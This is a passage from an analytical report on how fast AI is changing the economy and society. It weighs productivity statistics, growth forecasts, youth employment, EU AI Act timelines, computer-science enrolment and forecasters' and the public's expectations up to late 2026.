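If AI follows this pattern, companies that reorganise around it should outperform those that only buy subscriptions, and national productivity should grow faster as more companies reorganise. The analogy would fail if reorganised companies gained no lasting advantage, or if most companies reorganised and national productivity growth stayed the same.

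Some early evidence suggests that using AI raises productivity. The OECD describes a study of 12,000 EU firms by Aldasoro and colleagues, in which adopting AI raised output per hour by 4%. However, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) attributes that gain to more capital per worker, which would not raise total factor productivity (TFP). American research by Çakır Melek and Miller links AI use to faster productivity growth within industries since 2022, but not yet across a broad range of industries.

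If companies have yet to reorganise, most of the change in production is still to come, so a delay of this kind can't support the claim that a century of change has already happened.

### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve is a stronger defence because it implies that some of the change has already happened but isn't in the figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that companies adopting a new technology invest in things that statisticians mostly can't measure, such as retrained staff, new procedures and well-organised data.

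Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day. It moves ten of them to redesigning how the company works. Daily output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls too, although the ten are making something valuable. A few years later all 100 are back at their old jobs, and the new methods let them produce 120 units a day. Productivity now looks higher than it is, because nobody counted the redesign as an investment that contributed to the output. The dip and later rise form a J when plotted over time.

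Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figure, after counting the unmeasured investment that accompanied earlier computer hardware and software. That gap had built up over decades.

The same reasoning limits how much progress official statistics could be missing now. If TFP really rose by the number of years' worth of progress shown in the first column, but official TFP rose by only 7%, the difference must be output that the statistics didn't count.

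| Years of progress from 2017 to 2025 | Rise in true TFP | Extra uncounted output in 2025, relative to counted output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 14% |
| 50 | 64% | 53% |
| 100 | 170% | 152% |

For the J-curve to hide twenty years of progress, about an eighth of the labour and capital in American business would have to be producing uncounted investments, on top of whatever share was doing so in 2017. That shift would be very large, but perhaps not impossible. To hide a century of progress, the share would have to be about three fifths. Employers would have had to take most people off their normal work, which would have been noticed.

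The J-curve also implies that measured productivity will later grow faster than true productivity, as hidden investments produce returns. If companies' spending on reorganisation levels off and measured productivity growth doesn't surge within several years, the investments were either small or bad. A rise in productivity wouldn't prove the theory, since ordinary gains from AI would look the same at first. Better data would help to distinguish the two. New international accounting rules call for countries to report more detail on data, software and AI, but the OECD doesn't expect statistics that cover enough countries until the early 2030s.

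### Free and better services

GDP measures what people pay for. Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a medical letter may gain a lot, but GDP rises only by whatever the provider earns from advertising or other sales. GDP can fall if the person would otherwise have paid an expert.

Economists estimate the missing value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. Using this method, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson valued Americans' gains from generative AI in 2024, beyond what they paid for it, at about $97 billion, or about 0.3% of American GDP. According to the OECD, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this value rose substantially between July 2025 and March 2026. Even if it had grown tenfold, it would be about 3% of GDP, far below the 14% of uncounted output needed to hide just twenty years of progress.

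Statisticians can also miss improvements in quality. If a software company uses AI to make a better program but charges the same price, statisticians may record no change in output. The OECD notes that no accurate price indices adjust for the improving quality of AI systems themselves.

GDP also left out most of the benefit of earlier advances such as penicillin, radio broadcasts and web search. Missing value makes growth since 2017 look too slow compared with earlier decades only if statisticians now miss a larger share of it than they used to. If they do, the payments people demand to give up AI should keep rising much faster than GDP, and other signs of welfare, such as health or free time, should improve too.

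### How economists forecast AI's effect on growth

Forecasts of AI's future contribution differ by a factor of ten or more, although several of them use similar arithmetic. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His method multiplies the share of work that AI will take over or assist by the average cost saving:

gain in TFP = share of work AI could affect × share of that worth doing with AI × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

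The table compares his inputs with a more optimistic set. The 60% is an IMF estimate of the share of jobs in rich countries exposed to AI, and the 40% is how much ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks in an experiment. Lane cites both studies. The 50% is an assumption for illustration.

| Input | Acemoglu | Optimistic example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
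| Share of that worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| **Gain in TFP over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.4%** |

Tripling the share of work that AI could affect makes the biggest difference, but the gain is nearly ten times larger only because three moderately higher guesses multiply together. The optimistic total is close to Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year.

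Acemoglu's 23% now looks too low because it comes from research on when computer vision was cheap enough to replace people, and the price of running AI models has since fallen sharply. The 40% saving is probably too high for most work because it comes from short, self-contained writing tasks. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, also cited by Lane, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%.

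Other forecasts measure labour productivity, which usually rises by more than TFP because companies also buy new equipment. On that measure, Acemoglu's figure is about 0.12 points a year, and in 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast about 1.5. McKinsey's upper estimate of 3.4 points includes other kinds of automation. *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a central banker's estimate of 0.3 to 0.4 points a year if adoption is fast. *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (Reuters, 2026) gives a similar figure, with the 4% being the total for the decade.

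Even McKinsey's upper estimate, added to normal American growth of about 2%, gives roughly 5.5% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total factor productivity (TFP) alone to grow almost twice as fast. The calculation in the table assumes that AI makes existing work cheaper. It leaves out any speedup in invention from AI, which is the basis of MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. Lane notes that studies that include faster invention find larger gains, unless tasks that are hard to automate limit overall growth.

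### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI could also show up in employment before it shows up in output. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The paper ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then follows employment in each age group from late 2022.

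Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. This estimate compares workers within the same firms, so company-wide job cuts wouldn't affect it. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses came mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it, and pay changed little.

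*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, accounting and teaching. The results ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared people who had taken up chatbots with people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. Users reported saving about 3% of their time.

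Research from 2026 falls between the two. Massenkoff and McCrory, whose work Lane summarises, combined estimates of AI's capabilities with records of its use. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers since late 2022, but some signs that employers in exposed occupations had slowed their hiring of young people. Aldasoro and colleagues found no job losses at the European firms that adopted AI.

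These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A company that stops hiring junior programmers doesn't change the pay or hours of the programmers it already has, so the effect may not appear in a study of existing workers. It may not appear in unemployment figures either if graduates stay at university or take another kind of job. The affected group is also small. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, losing 13% of them would reduce total employment by about a quarter of a percent.

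The studies also cover different countries and periods. The Danish surveys ended before coding agents were in wide use, while the first version of the American study ran to July 2025. American technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found the decline when they left out technology firms, so over-hiring in that industry can't fully explain it. Their method can't rule out every other reason firms might want fewer beginners specifically in exposed jobs.

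Total employment shows no sign of collapse. In the third quarter of 2026, hours worked in American business were 0.2% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and employment in the euro area was up 0.4%, according to Eurostat. Workers' share of American business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, but that share can fall for many reasons besides AI.

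More recent payroll data could help identify the cause. If AI is responsible, the losses should grow as agents improve, spread to somewhat older workers and be largest at the firms that use AI most. If high interest rates and earlier over-hiring caused them, young people's employment in these occupations should recover as those pressures fade, even while AI use keeps rising.

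## How fast laws, schools and expectations have adjusted

A company can stop hiring beginners within months, but the degrees that train them and the laws that govern the company usually take years to change. In *Social Acceleration* (2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration. Technical acceleration is faster transport, communication and production. Social change accelerates when experience goes out of date sooner, so that a parent's career advice is less useful to a child. The pace of life accelerates when people fit more into each day, and they tend to feel short of time as a result.

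Rosa explains that faster technology often doesn't give people more free time because they use it to do more. If email halves the time a letter takes but an office worker writes four times as many letters, she spends twice as long on correspondence.

Benchmarks and time horizons measure only technical acceleration. If social change had also sped up tenfold, a law or qualification that used to stay useful for 40 years would now last four. No statistic measures this directly, but the dates of laws, enrolment figures and old forecasts give some idea of how soon people revise their laws, education and expectations.

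### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant and other legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between law, which takes years to change, and technology, which can change in months. Legislators have to notice a problem, consult, draft, vote and give companies time to comply, while courts have to wait until somebody brings a case.

Some of the delay is useful, because a law passed early may regulate the wrong thing. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard by the time people find out.

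### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposed rules depended on what an AI system was for, such as screening job applicants. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do thousands of things, and negotiators added those later.

The dates in the table come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The last column counts the models that set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index when they came out.

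| Step | Date | Time since proposal | New record-holders since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | – | – |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months | 1 (counting from 2023) |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 4 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 5 |
| Most other rules apply and enforcement starts | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 8 |
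| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | – |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | – |

Eighteen models, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, held the record between the start of 2023 and August 2026. This count is rough because it leaves out everything before 2023, and because o3-pro's gain of less than half a point over o3 adds as much to it as the large gain from the first reasoning models. The record score rose by 36 points between the political agreement and August 2026.

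The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first deadline by 16 months and the second by 12. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives a committee time to publish the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the first original deadline.

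The same amendment shows that the EU can also act quickly. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it took effect in December. Few people would defend such systems, and no committee had to write a standard first.

The EU adopted the AI Act about 1.4 times as fast as its earlier data protection law, the GDPR. The AI Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, compared with about four years and three months for the GDPR. But the whole GDPR applied within six years and four months of its proposal, and the last of the AI Act's high-risk rules will take almost a year longer than that. One comparison can't establish a trend, but this one shows no sign of a tenfold speed-up in lawmaking.

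A law can also go out of date after it passes. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. In late 2023, a handful of models, including GPT-4, exceeded that threshold. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the total at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would help only temporarily, since Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law, which should shorten the delay.

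### Autonomous weapons and acne prescriptions

Governments took much longer over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. They discussed them at the United Nations for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding.

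The talks began before the transformer existed, and AI changed greatly while they went on. But these governments decide by consensus and disagree about what they want. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Conflicting interests therefore explain the 13 years at least as much as the slowness of law does.

Utah has moved much faster. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

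A 2024 law made this possible by letting a state office relax particular rules for AI trials. A new pilot needs an agreement with that office instead of a legislative vote. The stakes are also low because the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

These cases show that laws can adjust to the same technology at very different speeds, and they suggest why. They can't show how long the law usually takes, because a different choice of cases would give a different answer. Finding an average would require listing every AI bill introduced in a given year and following all of them. Even then, bills that never pass have no date of application, and leaving them out would make legislatures look faster than they are.

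The measured delay also depends on the starting date. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply four years and three months after the proposal, two years and eight months after ChatGPT came out, and just over eight years after the transformer was introduced. Companies can set their own rules faster than any legislature, as Anthropic did with its threshold for a doubled pace of progress, but they can withdraw them just as easily.

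### Fewer students of computer science

Schools can change a rule quickly too. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May. Degree choices adjust more slowly, because students have to guess what the job market will look like several years later. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes Damia Sargent, who was in her last year of high school in 2022, when computer science looked like a safe choice. She graduated in the subject in 2026 and now works as a fast-food cashier while looking for a web developer job.

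Many younger students are choosing differently. The 2026 figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), and the 2025 figures come from two of the center's other publications, *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) and *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*.

| US students | Change in autumn 2025 | Change in autumn 2026 |
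|---|---|---|
| Computer and information science, four-year colleges | −8.1% | −12.4% |
| Computer and information science, graduate level | −14.0% | −10.4% |
| All subjects and levels | +1.0% | +0.2% |

Four-year colleges therefore lost about a fifth of their students in these subjects in two years (0.919 × 0.876 = 0.805). Their enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% in 2026. The 2026 figures are preliminary, but the equivalent estimate of the 2025 decline, 7.7% in *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* (2025), was close to the final figure.

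The fall followed years of growth. By MarketWatch's narrower definition, the number of students taking a four-year computer science degree rose 56% between 2018 and 2024, then fell 11% in 2025, leaving it 39% higher than in 2018.

AI probably explains some of the decline, but the enrolment data don't record why students chose as they did. Mehran Sahami, chair of computer science at Stanford, told MarketWatch (2026) that the causes include large layoffs at technology companies and the belief that AI will write more of the code. At Dartmouth College, the number of computer science majors peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. Computer science enrolment also rose and fell around the dot-com bubble of the early 2000s, for reasons unrelated to AI.

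The fall in graduate enrolment also has other explanations. Enrolment in master's programmes across all subjects fell by 3.7% in autumn 2026, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions the cost of study and new federal loan limits for graduate students. International graduate enrolment had already fallen by 4.3% that spring, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026).

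If fear of AI is the main cause of the decline, enrollment should also fall in other degrees that lead to jobs exposed to AI, and it shouldn't recover when technology companies start hiring again. Even that pattern would only show what students believe about AI, and they could be wrong about its effect on jobs.

Colleges adjust more slowly than their students. Dartmouth began planning a larger home for computer science in 2018 and opened it in 2022, after the number of majors had peaked. A college that gave computer scientists permanent posts five years ago can't easily reassign them to teach an unrelated subject such as nursing. Some academics defend the slowness. Michael Clarkson of Cornell told MarketWatch that good courses take a lot of investment and that universities shouldn't react instantly to changes in demand.

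### What forecasters expected in 2022

Old forecasts can show whether AI has progressed faster than people expected. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and experts in the subjects covered to predict, among other things, how well AI would do on three benchmarks by June 2025: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

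The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

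Information theory has a standard measure of how surprising an event is to someone who gave it a probability p:

surprise in bits = log₂(1 ÷ p)

One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. The Olympiad gold carried about 3.5 bits of surprise for the experts, a little less than four heads in a row, and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. Both groups were predicting the same event, so the gap of nearly two bits must come from differences between the forecasters. If everyone had confidently expected a gold medal in 2025, nobody would have been surprised, but AI would have improved just as fast. Surprise can show that progress was faster than people expected, but not how fast it was.

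In a separate study by the institute, most biosecurity experts also underestimated AI's progress. They thought it wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025.

### Progress that came late

Other predictions were too bold. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. Economists and machine-learning researchers predicted that AI would cut task times by nearly 40% in METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers, but the programmers took longer with AI. The participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how many machines would be removing carbon dioxide from the air.

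The climate questions matter because the claim of a compressed century is often about technology as a whole. If all technology had sped up without forecasters noticing, we would expect their forecasts to have been too pessimistic in every field.

People tend to remember the forecasts that were most wrong in the direction that suits their argument. A forecasting tournament is better evidence because its organisers fix the questions in advance. But a few benchmarks and one contest are a small sample, and they test the kinds of work at which AI has improved most.

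### Changing dates for human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares surveys that asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined estimate moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then jumped to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and probably caused much of the jump.

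Those dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the survey asked in 2023 about machines that could do every occupation, rather than every task, the answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. That gap is about five times as large as the change in the forecast over a very eventful year in AI.

A newer panel has changed its expectations less sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026, including answers from 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part nine months earlier. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and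 the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

The panel also estimated when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system on sale to the public would have to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

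The panel's short-range forecasts soon looked too low. The experts predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The typical expert expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030. By November, the best models could complete week-long tasks about half the time. If the tasks they could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than that, as in METR's original study, the figure was already about 7 to 10 hours.

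People who follow AI closely have revised their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) collects the dates that prominent forecasters have given for AGI over time. Most moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. The *AI 2027* researchers, known for their scenario of very rapid progress, also pushed their dates back that year. Everyone in the collection who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. Forecasters who revise together may be responding to the same new models, or to one another, so ten such revisions are weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

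### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Public concern about AI seems to have risen once and then levelled off. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. The large rise came after ChatGPT's release, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Concern is a poor guide to how fast people think AI is progressing, though, because their expectations can change while their level of concern stays the same.

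In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees about those beliefs directly, using mostly the same questions for both groups (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of their report, gives the average shares of work and the growth figures in the table.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
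|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| Growth in US GDP in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

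Only people with jobs were asked about their own work, and only adults who use AI at work were asked about time saved. Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into an economic model. In that model, beliefs about time saved explained more of the gap than anything else.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups disagreed mostly about how much AI will improve and how much time it saves.

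Anthropic's employees see models before the public does, which could make them better forecasters. But many of them write software, which is what AI does best, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply to work there. Many also own shares in the company. The public's forecast is high too, since growth of 5.4% would be more than twice the usual American rate.
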